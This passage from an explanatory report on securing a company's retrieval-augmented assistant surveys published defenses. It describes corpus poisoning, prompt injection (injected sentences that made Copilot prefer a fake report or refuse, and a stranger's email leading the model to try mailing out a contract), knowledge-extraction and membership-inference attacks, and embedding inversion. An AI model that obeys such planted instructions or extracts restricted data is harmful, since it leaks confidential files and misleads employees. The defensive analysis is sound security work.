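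The assistant can then give more credible sources more weight. Suppose an approved policy page counts four times as much as an ordinary wiki page. The policy then outweighs three forged wiki pages with a higher hotel limit by 4 to 3, but a fourth would produce a tie. In general, the right answer wins if its lead in total weight exceeds the weight the attacker can add.

Weights are only as reliable as the information they are based on. Xiang and colleagues leave ranking and timestamps out of their defense because an attacker can manipulate both. A company should base its weights on records that page authors can't edit, and never on a page's own claim to be official. Weighting also concentrates risk, since an attacker who steals one policy editor's password would control the passage that outvotes the others. If the policy page is out of date, the assistant will keep giving the old figure even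 when several ordinary pages have the new one.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some planted documents will get through, and the company then has to find them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system built for this. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer and needs only the question, the answer and access to the corpus.

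Suppose an employee reports that an answer gave a false hotel limit, and three of the five passages behind it were planted. RAGForensics repeats the search and asks a language model whether each passage contributed to that wrong answer. The model flags the three planted passages and clears the other two. The system removes the three and searches again, which returns the two cleared passages and three new ones. If the model clears the new ones too, the top five results have all been cleared and the process ends. Each round checks only the top results because checking the millions of other documents would be slow and would produce many false positives.

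Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked against three attacks on three datasets, and against two more attacks designed to evade it. They also note that some reported errors come from the model's own faulty knowledge rather than from poisoning, and say their system can distinguish the two.

They argue that tracing poisoned text should take priority over building more elaborate defenses, which stronger attackers will get around. That seems only half right for a company, because tracing starts after someone has noticed the mistake, and by then an employee may have sent money to the false bank account. A forged page that affects 20 answers a day will have affected 100 by the time someone reports it on the fifth day. The company can then use retrieval logs to find those answers and provenance records to find other pages by the same author, which a search based on one question would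 miss.

A dishonest employee could also misuse the reports. The judging model looks for passages that support the reported answer, so reporting a correct answer as wrong might get the genuine policy removed. The company can reduce this risk by setting flagged pages aside, so that they no longer affect answers, until a person has reviewed them.

### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues instead assume that some planted passages will reach the model, and they designed RobustRAG to limit their effect. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and software combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a planted one can affect how it uses the rest.

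If two of ten retrieved passages are planted, they displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving eight genuine passages. Suppose an employee asks whether the Paris hotel limit is €160, €180 or €400. Six genuine passages give €180, an old page gives €160, and one contains nothing relevant. The attacker's best option is to make both planted passages support €160, which brings it to three votes. €180 still wins with six, so the planted passages can't change the answer, whatever they contain.

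In voting, planted passages cannot change the result if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number planted. With two planted passages, a 5-to-2 lead is safe because the worst outcome is 5 to 4, but a 4-to-2 lead is not, because the attacker can force a tie.

A certificate proves that the answer to one question is correct whatever the attacker plants, up to a stated number of passages, even if the attacker knows the whole system. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that have such a certificate. Computing it requires the genuine passages and the correct answers, so it should be measured before deployment. In live use the company has neither, but it can still check the margin of the vote. If the winning answer leads by at least three votes among all ten passages, no two passages can have decided the result.

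Employees usually ask open questions, where "€180" and "up to 180 euros a night" are the same answer in different words. For these, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps those that reach the threshold

μ = min(αn, β),

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer and α and β are settings. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again.

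The researchers' settings for short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3, suit a single planted passage. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so two planted passages that agree on €400 would get it onto the list. Raising α to 0.3 raises the threshold to 3 and removes €400, provided at least seven of the ten passages produce an answer. But if the attacker plants the old figure of €160 instead, it reaches three mentions and stays on the list with €180, and the model has to choose between them. The certification procedure tries every combination of such borderline keywords and takes the worst result, which helps explain why open questions are harder to certify.

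A second version adds up, for each possible next token, the probabilities the model assigns using each passage separately. It repeats this at every step as the model writes. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so in the simplest setting, two planted passages cannot displace the leading token if it is ahead by more than 2.

The table shows results for two small open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 100 questions per test. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. All the certified figures are for one hostile passage in ten.

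| Test | Ordinary RAG, no attack (Llama 2) | RobustRAG, no attack (Llama 2) | Certified, one passage added (both models) | Certified, one passage edited (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69–71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | 61% | 61–64% | 31–38% | 23–28% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 57% | 53–56% | 26–36% | 13–20% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In tests of actual attacks with one planted passage, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, while ordinary RAG did so up to 97% of the time on short questions when the passage contained an instruction. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. Its keyword version also weakens attacks like Blocker because it ignores any passage that produces only "I don't know".

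### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows. With three planted passages in ten, Mistral's certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was still above 50%. It fell to zero with five, the number that PoisonedRAG plants for each question. RobustRAG therefore depends on the earlier controls to keep most planted documents out of the results. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines results from several small samples of the retrieved passages, also tests small numbers of planted passages. By default, it retrieves eight passages and poisons one (20%, rounded down).

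The guarantee also requires several genuine passages that agree. Xiang and colleagues used Google Search, where many sites repeat the same fact. A company wiki may have only one page that gives the Paris hotel limit, and two forged pages would then outvote it. For questions like this, restricting who can edit pages and giving approved pages more weight offer more protection than a vote.

An attacker with an employee's password can also edit a good page instead of adding a bad one. This removes a correct vote and adds a false one, which is why the values in the last column of the table are lower. Questions that need facts from two documents are also a problem because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this.

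The certificate covers only the text of an answer. If the model can send email while it reads a planted passage in isolation, the passage could make it send a message before the vote. The separate calls should therefore run without access to tools.

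## Returning only what the user may read

The retriever has to apply the same permissions as the systems the documents came from, because a genuine document can do as much harm as a forged one if the assistant shows it to the wrong person. The payroll file is accurate, and the wiki page about closing the Lyon office was properly reviewed, but most employees are not allowed to read either.

### How a retriever becomes a confused deputy

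Developers often run the retriever under the same account as the ingestion program, which has to read everything it indexes, because that is the easiest arrangement. When a salesperson asks about a colleague's salary, the search can then read the payroll file even though the salesperson can't. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone can trick it into using its own permissions on their behalf, in this case by asking an ordinary question.

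A prompt that tells the model to keep salaries secret is a poor fix because an injected instruction may override it. *SD-RAG* (2026) criticizes existing approaches for exposing access-controlled text directly to the model, and enforces disclosure rules outside the generation step. If an employee may not open a document at all, the simplest rule is never to retrieve it for them.

A deputy can also misuse permissions that the user does have. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answered from documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The attacker was an ordinary employee who could write a document and share it with colleagues, but who did not alter their questions and had no access to their other documents.

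A fake sales report alone did not replace the genuine one, because Copilot presented both, with links to each. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the fake took priority over other documents, Copilot used only the fake. Other added sentences made Copilot omit the citation or refuse to answer any question on the topic, even though the genuine report was still there. The attack let an employee with no right to edit or delete the genuine report in effect remove it from a colleague's answers.

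With 500 genuine documents on the topic and five malicious ones, the fake information took over the answers after 336 seconds. Tighter permissions that let the attacker open only half of the genuine documents delayed this to 587 seconds but did not prevent it.

Newer models resist injected instructions better, so these sentences may no longer work. The paper's findings on deleted documents are probably less outdated, because they depend on the index and not on the model.

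### Deleted documents that still answer questions

RoyChowdhury and colleagues deleted documents and then repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed. Copilot kept using a deleted fake report for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. When the researchers removed the text but kept the document, the delays rose to 74 and 183 seconds. An answer based on a deleted report could still cite it with a broken link.

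This happens because Copilot searches a periodically refreshed index, not the documents themselves. The researchers argue that the same delay could expose a confidential file that someone shares by mistake, even if they unshare it before anyone opens it. This is a plausible inference, but the researchers measured deletions, not permission changes.

Other copies can last much longer than three minutes. If an employee saves an answer containing a false sales figure as a new report, the figure remains after the original is deleted, and the assistant may later cite the new report. The company therefore needs to remove a deleted document from the index, caches and the agent's memory, and trace the answers the document influenced.

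### Telling the retriever who is asking

To apply permissions, the retriever needs the employee's identity and a record of who may read each passage. The employee signs in through the company's login service, which issues a short-lived signed token. The assistant's software sends the token to the retriever with the question. The retriever checks the signature, looks up the employee's groups and searches only the passages those groups may read.

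The user's identity must not pass through the model. If the model fills in the user's name when it requests a search, a hostile email could cause it to enter the finance director's name instead. Ordinary code should attach the user's token after the model has written the request, both for searches and for calls to other tools.

Some answers have more than one reader. In a group chat, the assistant should use only passages that every member may read. A cached answer should go only to employees who may read all the passages it was based on. Otherwise, a salesperson could receive the answer to the finance director's earlier question about salaries.

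### Keeping permissions with each passage

A document's permissions normally apply to the whole file, but the retriever works with passages. When the ingestion program cuts a payroll file into 30 passages, it has to attach the file's permissions to all 30. *SEAL-Tag* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2026) points out that RAG systems often discard metadata showing how sensitive a text is. A name may be harmless in a public directory but highly sensitive in a list of cancer patients, and the passage alone may not show which one it came from.

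Permissions should name groups where possible. If a passage is open to the finance group, an employee who leaves that group loses access as soon as the retriever looks up the membership again, without any change to the index.

A user needs permission to read every source document to see text derived from them. Suppose 400 employees may read one report, 300 may read another, and 100 may read both. Only those 100 should see a summary of the two reports.

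### Checking before or after ranking

Let D_u be the part of the corpus D that user u may read. A system that checks permissions before ranking searches only D_u and returns R(q, D_u) for query q. One that checks after ranking searches all of D and then removes what the user may not read, which leaves R(q, D) ∩ D_u.

Checking permissions after retrieval is easier to add to an existing system, but it works badly for employees with limited access. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the corpus, and the retriever fetches the top 20 passages before the check. If permission and relevance are independent, an average of one passage passes the check (20 × 0.05). The chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance that at least five pass, the number the assistant normally uses, is only about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of five readable passages, the retriever would have to fetch about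 180.

Permission and relevance are rarely independent. Salespeople mostly ask about sales and are allowed to read most of the sales documents, so they would do better than these figures, while an employee who asks about an unfamiliar department would do worse.

Late checks also let forbidden documents affect the results. If a question about closing the Lyon office returns nothing while similar questions about other offices return many results, an employee can guess that restricted pages exist. A malicious employee could also create 20 private pages that closely match a common question. These pages would fill the top 20 results in colleagues' searches, and the check would then remove them all, leaving colleagues with no results.

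Checking permissions before ranking avoids these problems but can slow the search. Many fast vector indexes follow links between similar passages rather than comparing the question with every passage. If the employee may read only a small share of the passages, such a search can hit dead ends and either take longer or miss good results. If that share is 5% of one million passages, the retriever could instead compare the question with all 50,000 readable ones.

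### When permissions go stale

The permissions in the index are copies and can be out of date. If the ingestion program refreshes them every hour, a page that someone restricts at a random moment stays exposed for 30 minutes on average and an hour at worst. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that updating the index in real time takes more computing and slows responses.

The company should send revocations and deletions to the index immediately, since delay matters most there. New access can wait for the hourly refresh, because a late grant only inconveniences someone.

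A second check can catch permission changes that reach the index late. The retriever searches only the passages that the index marks as readable, then checks the employee's current permissions for the five best in the source system. At 10,000 questions a day, that adds 50,000 lookups. If a lookup fails or the employee no longer has access, the retriever drops the passage and tries the next one. Filtering by the index first ensures that enough passages pass the second check.

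### Copying a corpus through questions

Even when permissions are correct, someone can copy everything an account may read. A thief with one employee's password could do this page by page, but an assistant that finds and repeats text makes it faster. The risk is greater for a medical assistant that answers from other patients' records, because a permission check can't protect those records.

Zhenting Qi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of extraction on customized versions of ChatGPT in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024). With 100 questions, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book word for word, but only 3% of a corpus of 1,569,000 words. That is roughly 32,000 and 47,000 words, so the number of questions seems to have limited extraction more than corpus size did.

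*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks under the same conditions on four collections: medical conversations, corporate emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. In most of the attacks, one part of each question steers the search toward new material and another asks the model to repeat what the search returns.

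The benchmark's search score is the number of different passages retrieved divided by the total retrieved, including repeats. If 200 questions return five passages each, a score of 61% means about 610 different passages. That would be most of a small handbook but less than 0.1% of a million-passage corpus.

| How the attacker chooses the next question | No defense | No defense, with more varied questions | Minimum similarity required |
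|---|---|---|---|
| Aims away from text already taken (DGEA) | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% |
| Aims at randomly chosen embeddings | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% |
| Alternates new topics with text next to earlier finds (CopyBreak) | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Asks natural questions on related topics (IKEA) | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% |
| Combines random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% |
| Writes random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

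DGEA has the highest score in the first column, but it works well only if the attacker uses the same encoder as the retriever. IKEA and CopyBreak don't require the attacker to know which encoder the retriever uses, so they are more realistic threats to a company that keeps its encoder private.

The last column shows the effect of dropping passages that are not similar enough to the question. This weakens the attacks that use unnatural text but does little against CopyBreak. IKEA's score rises, perhaps because the threshold removes repeats from the total. A much stricter threshold reduced almost every attack's score to near zero, but it also made the retriever miss many passages that legitimate questions needed.

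A language model that screened questions for signs of theft blocked most attacks, but not IKEA, whose questions look like those of an ordinary user. Because it asks such questions, IKEA gets paraphrases instead of exact text. On a Vietnamese medical collection, its answers had 2% verbatim overlap with the retrieved passages, compared with 99% for DGEA. Paraphrasing would make a stolen novel much less valuable to the thief, but a paraphrased medical record can still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

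Asking the model to summarize passages instead of repeating them reduced copying in all six attacks. Summarizing has little downside in an assistant that answers questions, though it would annoy an employee who needs the exact wording of a contract.

The models in this benchmark, including GPT-4o, are old, but better models won't necessarily copy less. Qi and colleagues found that the closed models repeated more retrieved text than the smaller open ones, and attribute this to the closed models' greater skill at following instructions. Attackers are also getting better at sorting what they receive. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to separate private text from the model's general knowledge when an answer mixes the two.

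### Finding out whether a document is there

Sometimes the mere presence of a document is sensitive. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a document, or knows much of what it says, and tries to find out whether it is in the corpus. For example, confirming that a disciplinary letter is in the personnel index would show that a complaint had led to action.

Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game. A fair coin flip determines whether the document is in the corpus. The attacker asks a question, sees the answer and guesses whether the document is there. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the system hides the document's presence or absence only if no attacker can do noticeably better than that.

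An answer can reveal that a document is in the corpus without quoting it. In *BudgetLeak* (2025), the attacker repeats a question with different limits on answer length, such as 10, 20 and 30 tokens, and measures how close each response comes to the expected text. How this closeness changes with length helps the attacker tell whether a document is in the corpus. A company can make this attack harder by not letting users set the limit.

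Choi, Park and colleagues observe in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* that the questions in such attacks usually resemble one document very closely and no others. Their defense detects this pattern and hides the document. But an employee looking for a particular policy may write the same kind of question.

For documents that the employee may not read, checking permissions before ranking is a much stronger defense. The forbidden letter is not in D_u, so the search returns the same passages whether or not the letter exists, and the attacker's chance of guessing correctly stays at 50%. Response times or a shared cache could still reveal something. Checking after ranking doesn't give this protection, because the letter can push other passages out of the results before the check removes it.

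### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who steals the index may be able to recover text from the embeddings without the documents. If the attacker can use the same encoder, they can guess a text, embed it, compare the result with the stolen embedding and revise the guess. Morris and colleagues trained a model to do this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes. A typical passage is longer and harder to recover in full, but the attacker may need only a name and a diagnosis.

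Keeping the encoder secret helps less than it once did. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into the vector space of a known one and inferred sensitive facts about the original texts.

The company should therefore protect the index, its backups and any test copies as carefully as the documents, and delete a document's embeddings along with the document. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, an anonymous conference submission, proposes multiplying all embeddings by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities that the retriever needs. This adds little delay, but an attacker who obtains enough texts with their transformed embeddings could estimate the matrix.

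### Limiting questions and sessions

The simplest defense against extraction is to limit how many questions each account may ask. If 2,000 employees share the 10,000 daily questions, they average five each, so a daily limit of 50 would affect few of them. At the benchmark's rates for IKEA and DGEA, a thief who used all 50 would still collect roughly 60 to 150 new passages a day. The limit slows the theft and gives someone time to notice it, but can't prevent it. Counting the different documents an account retrieves would work better than counting questions, because ordinary employees tend to return to the same pages.

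A limit on the number of questions does not stop an attacker who needs only a few answers. Suppose the assistant may give statistics about employees but may not reveal who works part-time. An attacker learns from it that 40 of the 2,000 employees work in Lyon, that four of those 40 joined in 2019, and that one of those four works part-time. Each answer looks harmless, but an attacker with even a rough idea of the four people's working hours may be able to identify the part-time employee.

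To catch this, the system has to keep a record of what it has already disclosed. It could then refuse any answer that, combined with earlier ones, narrows a group to fewer than five people. The record should be kept per account, since an attacker could otherwise clear it by starting a new conversation. Refusing these answers will sometimes block legitimate work in the personnel department, and the record becomes another store of sensitive data.

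SEAL-Tag deals with part of this problem. The model drafts an answer, then fills in a table of the personal details in the draft, the passages they came from, and the risk that together they identify someone. A separate program calculates a risk score from the table and allows the answer, masks details or refuses. Additional evidence of risk can never lower the score. Xie and colleagues recognize that attackers may spread a theft over several questions, but the program scores one draft at a time, so a company would have to add its own record of earlier disclosures.

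In tests with a small Llama model, SEAL-Tag cut the success rate of CopyBreak from 81.9% to 9.5%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 51.1% on general questions and from 72.8% to 70.8% on medical questions. When the attacker told the model to leave the table empty, the attack succeeded 11.2% of the time. These are good results, but they come from the system's inventors, who trained and tested it on the same kind of synthetic data. The table also depends on a model that has processed the attacker's text, and the scoring program can evaluate only what the model puts in the table.

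The reported delay looks too low. Xie and colleagues report 18 milliseconds, compared with 1,450 for sending the answer to GPT-4o for review. But they also say that the table adds about 20 tokens and that the model produces 48 tokens a second, so generating the table would take about 400 milliseconds. The employee must also wait for the complete draft and its audit before seeing any of the answer.

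### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what the system produces. Imagine two copies of the assistant, identical except that one has an extra document. If both give every possible answer with nearly the same probability, nobody can tell from an answer which copy produced it. Formally, for two corpora X and X′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

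P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the system, ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, ε = 0.1 allows the document to raise the probability of an answer by at most 11%. At ε = 5, the document could make the answer 148 times as likely, which is too weak a limit to offer much protection. Privacy loss also accumulates with each question. Under the simplest accounting, 200 questions at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 20, which offers no meaningful protection.

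Arzanipour and colleagues describe adding random noise to each document's similarity score before choosing the top k. At ε = 1, their noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. In the extraction benchmark, the scores for naturally worded questions centered on about 0.4, so noise this large would make the choice of passages almost random. Noise in the scores is also not enough by itself, because if the model quotes a passage that the retriever selected, the answer contains text that a corpus without that passage could not have supplied.

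DPVoteRAG, a method inspired by differential privacy, instead combines votes from several generated answers. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on general questions from 51.3% to 26.2%, and the CopyBreak attack still succeeded 44.9% of the time. The comparison may be unfair because they were testing a rival to their own system, but DPVoteRAG probably does reduce accuracy substantially.

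Many of the company assistant's answers depend on a single document. If only one wiki page gives the hotel limit for Paris, a differentially private system, which hides the influence of any one page, can't reliably give the limit. Differential privacy better suits questions about many records, such as how often patients with a certain condition respond to a drug.

Other methods change the text before the model reads it. *VAGUE‐Gate* (Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues) drops less useful words and paraphrases the rest under a privacy budget. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues) replaces private documents with synthetic ones. Both could work for general medical advice, but an employee who asks when a supplier's contract ends needs the real date.

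### Encrypted and isolated retrieval

Encrypted retrieval mainly protects against whoever runs the search server. *PIR-RAG* (2025) uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a user fetch passages without revealing the question to the server. This would help if the company rented its index from an outside provider and did not want that provider to see employees asking about a merger. It does not stop an employee from extracting documents by asking questions.

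The main drawback of hiding the question from the server is delay. Skipping a passage would reveal that the employee did not want it, so basic designs must process the whole index for every question. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) say in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that searching encrypted data scales poorly and that secure hardware is still hard to combine with vector search. Searching on the employee's own device also hides the question, but limited memory restricts the index size and may reduce answer quality.

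Isolation is cheaper and more useful to the company. Personnel files can have their own index, reached through an account that the general assistant can't use. A mistake in the general assistant's permission filter would then expose other restricted pages but not the payroll file. A personnel manager whose question involves both the payroll file and the wiki would need two searches, and the combined answer would have to stay out of the general assistant's cache and memory.

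## Choosing where the gateway sits

Permission checks belong in the retriever, but the company assistant's other checks could go in several places. A check's position limits what it can detect, however accurate it is. A check between the assistant and its users never receives the stranger's email that contains a hostile instruction. A check on outgoing network traffic may catch the stolen contract, but it has no record of what the employee asked for.

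### What a checker has to be

The security standard for this kind of component is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every request, resist tampering by the programs it checks, and be small enough to verify. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its gateway checks calls made under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools on other servers. The gateway runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system.

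Son mainly objects that many current safeguards are libraries running inside the agent's own process. Other code in that process has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check, replace it or alter the result. This is a serious weakness in an agent that runs code it has written. The company assistant is in less danger because its model produces only text and tool requests, and ordinary code decides what to do with them. But if an attacker manages to run code in the assistant's process, the library no longer protects anything, while a separate gateway running under its own account still might.

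It is hard to ensure that a gateway checks every request. The first version of Son's paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. The revised version counts 59 paths and reports that six reach the system's resources without passing through the gateway.

Son's design has more trouble with the third requirement. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and one of the gateway's six checks is a language model with billions of parameters, whose outputs nobody can verify in advance. Yet the gateway relies heavily on that check. On Son's own set of 101 test prompts, removing it cut the F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.789 to 0.357.

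The company can accept this if it keeps the two kinds of check separate. A short list of fixed rules decides what the assistant may do, and the classifier can only add restrictions. An attacker who fools the classifier still can't send mail to a recipient the rules forbid. Two engineers can review the rules in an afternoon.

### Five positions

A gateway between the user and the application can inspect the question, the account it came from and the finished answer. It can turn away people who haven't signed in, limit the number of questions and block an answer that contains a card number, but it doesn't receive the retrieved passages. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* recommends checking requests and responses for a simple chatbot, and adds document scanning for a RAG application.

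An LLM gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, sits between the application and the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* explains that applications send their requests to the gateway, which forwards them to the right model provider. A gateway here can inspect everything the model reads and writes, including requests for tools, which is more than it could inspect from any other single position. But it receives the text already assembled, so it can't distinguish an approved policy from a stranger's email unless the application labels each passage with its source.

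A gateway between the retriever and the model receives the passages separately, with their provenance records, so it can drop one and let the others through, though this placement doesn't ensure that it drops the right one. The gateway doesn't check text that enters by another route, such as a file the employee attaches or a note in the assistant's memory, unless the developers send that text through it too.

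A gateway between the agent and its tools receives each call with its arguments, such as an email's recipient and attachments. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by the earliest component that could enforce a defense, and names a second component as a fallback. It describes the host application, which turns the model's output into tool calls, as the last programmable control point before a call. It also found that existing defenses concentrate on the tools themselves and leave gaps in the host application, the network connections and the supply of third-party tools.

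A gateway in this position approves what the agent asks for, which may not be what the tool does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. The agent's call would have named a legitimate recipient, and the server added the hidden copy afterward. The paper proposes a gateway as the single enforcement point for MCP, and all three authors work for companies in the security or MCP business. Their Postmark example shows why a company using a gateway also has to vet the servers behind it.

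A gateway on outgoing network traffic can inspect where data is going, how much is being sent, and, if it can decrypt the traffic, the content. It covers every program on the machines behind it, including a compromised tool. It can't determine whether the employee wanted the data sent, and it does little to stop data leaving through a permitted service. In the Postmark case, for example, the hidden copies may well have left through Postmark, like the rest of the mail.

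| Position | Can inspect | Cannot inspect | Can stop | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and application | Question, account, final answer | Passages, tool calls | Floods of questions, typed attacks, secrets in answers | Checking every request, because hostile text also arrives by email |
| Application and model | Everything the model reads and writes | The source of unlabeled passages, what tools do | A model call, a response, a tool request | Resisting tampering, because it often holds every provider's key |
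| Retriever and model | Each passage and its provenance | Text from other routes, later actions | A single passage | Being small enough to verify, because it usually needs a classifier |
| Agent and tools | Tool, arguments, the user's token, results | What the tool does after the call | A forbidden or unconfirmed action | Checking every request, if the agent has credentials of its own |
| Outgoing network | Destination, volume, sometimes content | The employee's wishes, the question | Connections to unlisted destinations | Checking every request, because an employee's browser may connect from elsewhere |

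For the company assistant, the last two positions should be set up first, because they cover the harmful actions and fixed rules can handle most of the checking there. The passage check should come next, because later rules won't detect a false bank account in an answer. The company also needs a light check at the front for sign-in and question limits. A gateway in front of the model is useful for managing costs and keys, but the assistant could do without it for security.

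### How a direct connection defeats the design

If a mail server password is left in the assistant's settings, an attacker who takes over the assistant's process can log in to the mail server directly and bypass the tool gateway's recipient rules.

Such a gap won't show up in the gateway's own records. Suppose an old version of the assistant's phone app sends 200 of the 10,000 daily questions straight to the model provider. A gateway in front of the model then logs 9,800 questions and 9,800 checks, which looks like perfect coverage. The company would find the other 200 only by comparing the log with the provider's bill.

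The remedy is to keep the credentials only in the gateway and block every other way out. Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, describe a platform that blocks the other ways out. All external web, database and file operations pass through one tool gateway, and network rules let only that gateway reach the outside world. A company can test its own version by trying to reach the mail server, the model provider and a public website from the assistant's machine without using the gateway. All three attempts should fail, and the test is worth repeating after every release.

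### One question on its way through

An employee asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's messages and confirm the new delivery date. The front check identifies the employee and attaches a token to the question. The retriever returns four genuine passages and an email in which a stranger mentions the supplier and tells the assistant to send out the contract. The passage check receives all five and their senders, but suppose it misses the hostile one.

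The model follows instructions from both the employee and the stranger. It looks up the contract and writes two requests for the mail tool, one to confirm the date to the supplier and one to send the contract to an unknown address. The tool gateway finds the supplier in the company's contact records and allows the first message. It holds the second and shows the employee the address and the attachment's name. The employee never asked for this message and cancels it. If the assistant's process had tried to send the contract directly to an outside server, the network rule would have blocked the connection.

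The same design does much worse if the stranger's email just gives a false delivery date. The assistant confirms that date to the correct supplier, so it breaks no rule about recipients. Only the passage check, or an employee who notices the sender's name beside the date, could prevent that.

A sequence of calls can also be harmful even when each call is harmless on its own. Reading the contract is normal, and so is writing to a known contact. Son lists this among the threats and concludes that a gateway must consider sequences as well as single calls, so the tool gateway has to record what the agent has already read.

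### Failing open or closed

When a check breaks, a gateway can fail closed, which stops the traffic, or fail open, which lets it continue unchecked. Son's gateway denies every tool call if its language model is unavailable. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release notes describe an option to fail open, which logs the failed check and continues the request.

If a gateway fails closed, its faults become outages, and these faults are not rare. LiteLLM (2026) reports that in April, a brief database failure could freeze its gateway for 30 to 120 seconds, long enough for the hosting system to treat it as dead and kill it. Between September 7 and 9, a memory fault took down one customer's gateways in two waves, and one process grew to 61 GB.

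If the gateway fails open, an attacker who can make the check crash or time out can choose which questions go unchecked. This risk exists even if the check is down only 0.1% of the time, which would leave about ten of the assistant's 10,000 daily questions unchecked.

The company can decide separately for each action what happens when a check is down. If the passage classifier is down, the assistant can still answer from approved wiki pages, but not from email or the web. If the recipient check is down, the assistant sends no email. Employees will complain about the second rule during an outage, but they can still send the message themselves.

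### Holding the answer, and bothering the employee

Chat products usually stream an answer, displaying it as the model writes it, and the gateway can't retract text that an employee has already read. If the gateway held the whole answer to check it, an employee would wait a little over six seconds for the first word of a 300-token answer at 48 tokens a second, the speed in the SEAL-Tag tests. Checking blocks of 50 tokens cuts that wait to about a second, plus the time for the check. But if a card number is split across two blocks, the first half may be on the screen before the gateway can recognize it.

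The gateway can reasonably stream most of the assistant's answers, because the retriever has already applied the employee's permissions. But it should hold each tool call until the call is complete and checked, because a sent email can't be recalled. Son measured about 358 milliseconds for one verdict from the language model and 11.3 microseconds for all the other checks together. That delay is hardly noticeable before an email goes out, but running the language model check on five passages, one after another, would add 1.8 seconds to every answer.

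The gateway also has to either block what it flags or warn someone about it. A warning helps only if the recipient has information the gateway lacks. An employee knows whether they meant to email a new supplier, so asking them makes sense. If 100 messages a day need confirmation and the company has 2,000 employees, each employee gets a request about every 20 working days, which is rare enough that they may still read it.

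An employee usually can't judge whether a flagged passage is hostile. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the passage check flags about 500 harmless passages a day, and if each one produced a warning, employees would soon learn to click past the warnings. It is better to drop the passage and put a short note under the answer with a link to the source. Employees need the note because the missing passage may be the one with the correct hotel limit. Before setting the threshold for a new rule, the company can run the rule for two weeks in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked.

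### What to log, and for how long

An investigator needs to know who asked, which passages the model received and their versions, which tools it called, and the result of each check, including the version of the rules it used. Son's gateway records the time, the agent, the tool, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the arguments, the verdict and the layer that produced it. Each record also contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old record breaks the chain. The chain starts again whenever the system restarts, so someone could remove records at that point without breaking it.

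A hash keeps the text out of the log, but an attacker who suspects a message went to one of 500 suppliers can hash all 500 addresses and look for a match in the log. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the log.

Logs that contain full text are more useful in an investigation but much more dangerous if stolen. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that when a company's custom check returned the whole request, its logs could include the request's credentials in plain text, exposing them to anyone who could read the logs.

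The company has to set a policy on how long to keep logs, because storage costs won't force it to delete anything. At 2 kilobytes each, the 50,000 passages the assistant retrieves in a day come to 100 megabytes, or 9 gigabytes in 90 days. One workable arrangement is to keep full text for two weeks, readable by a few investigators, and references to passages for a year. The references have to last longer than a month because a poisoned memory note can take effect a month after the email that caused it. The gateway should never log passwords or tokens.

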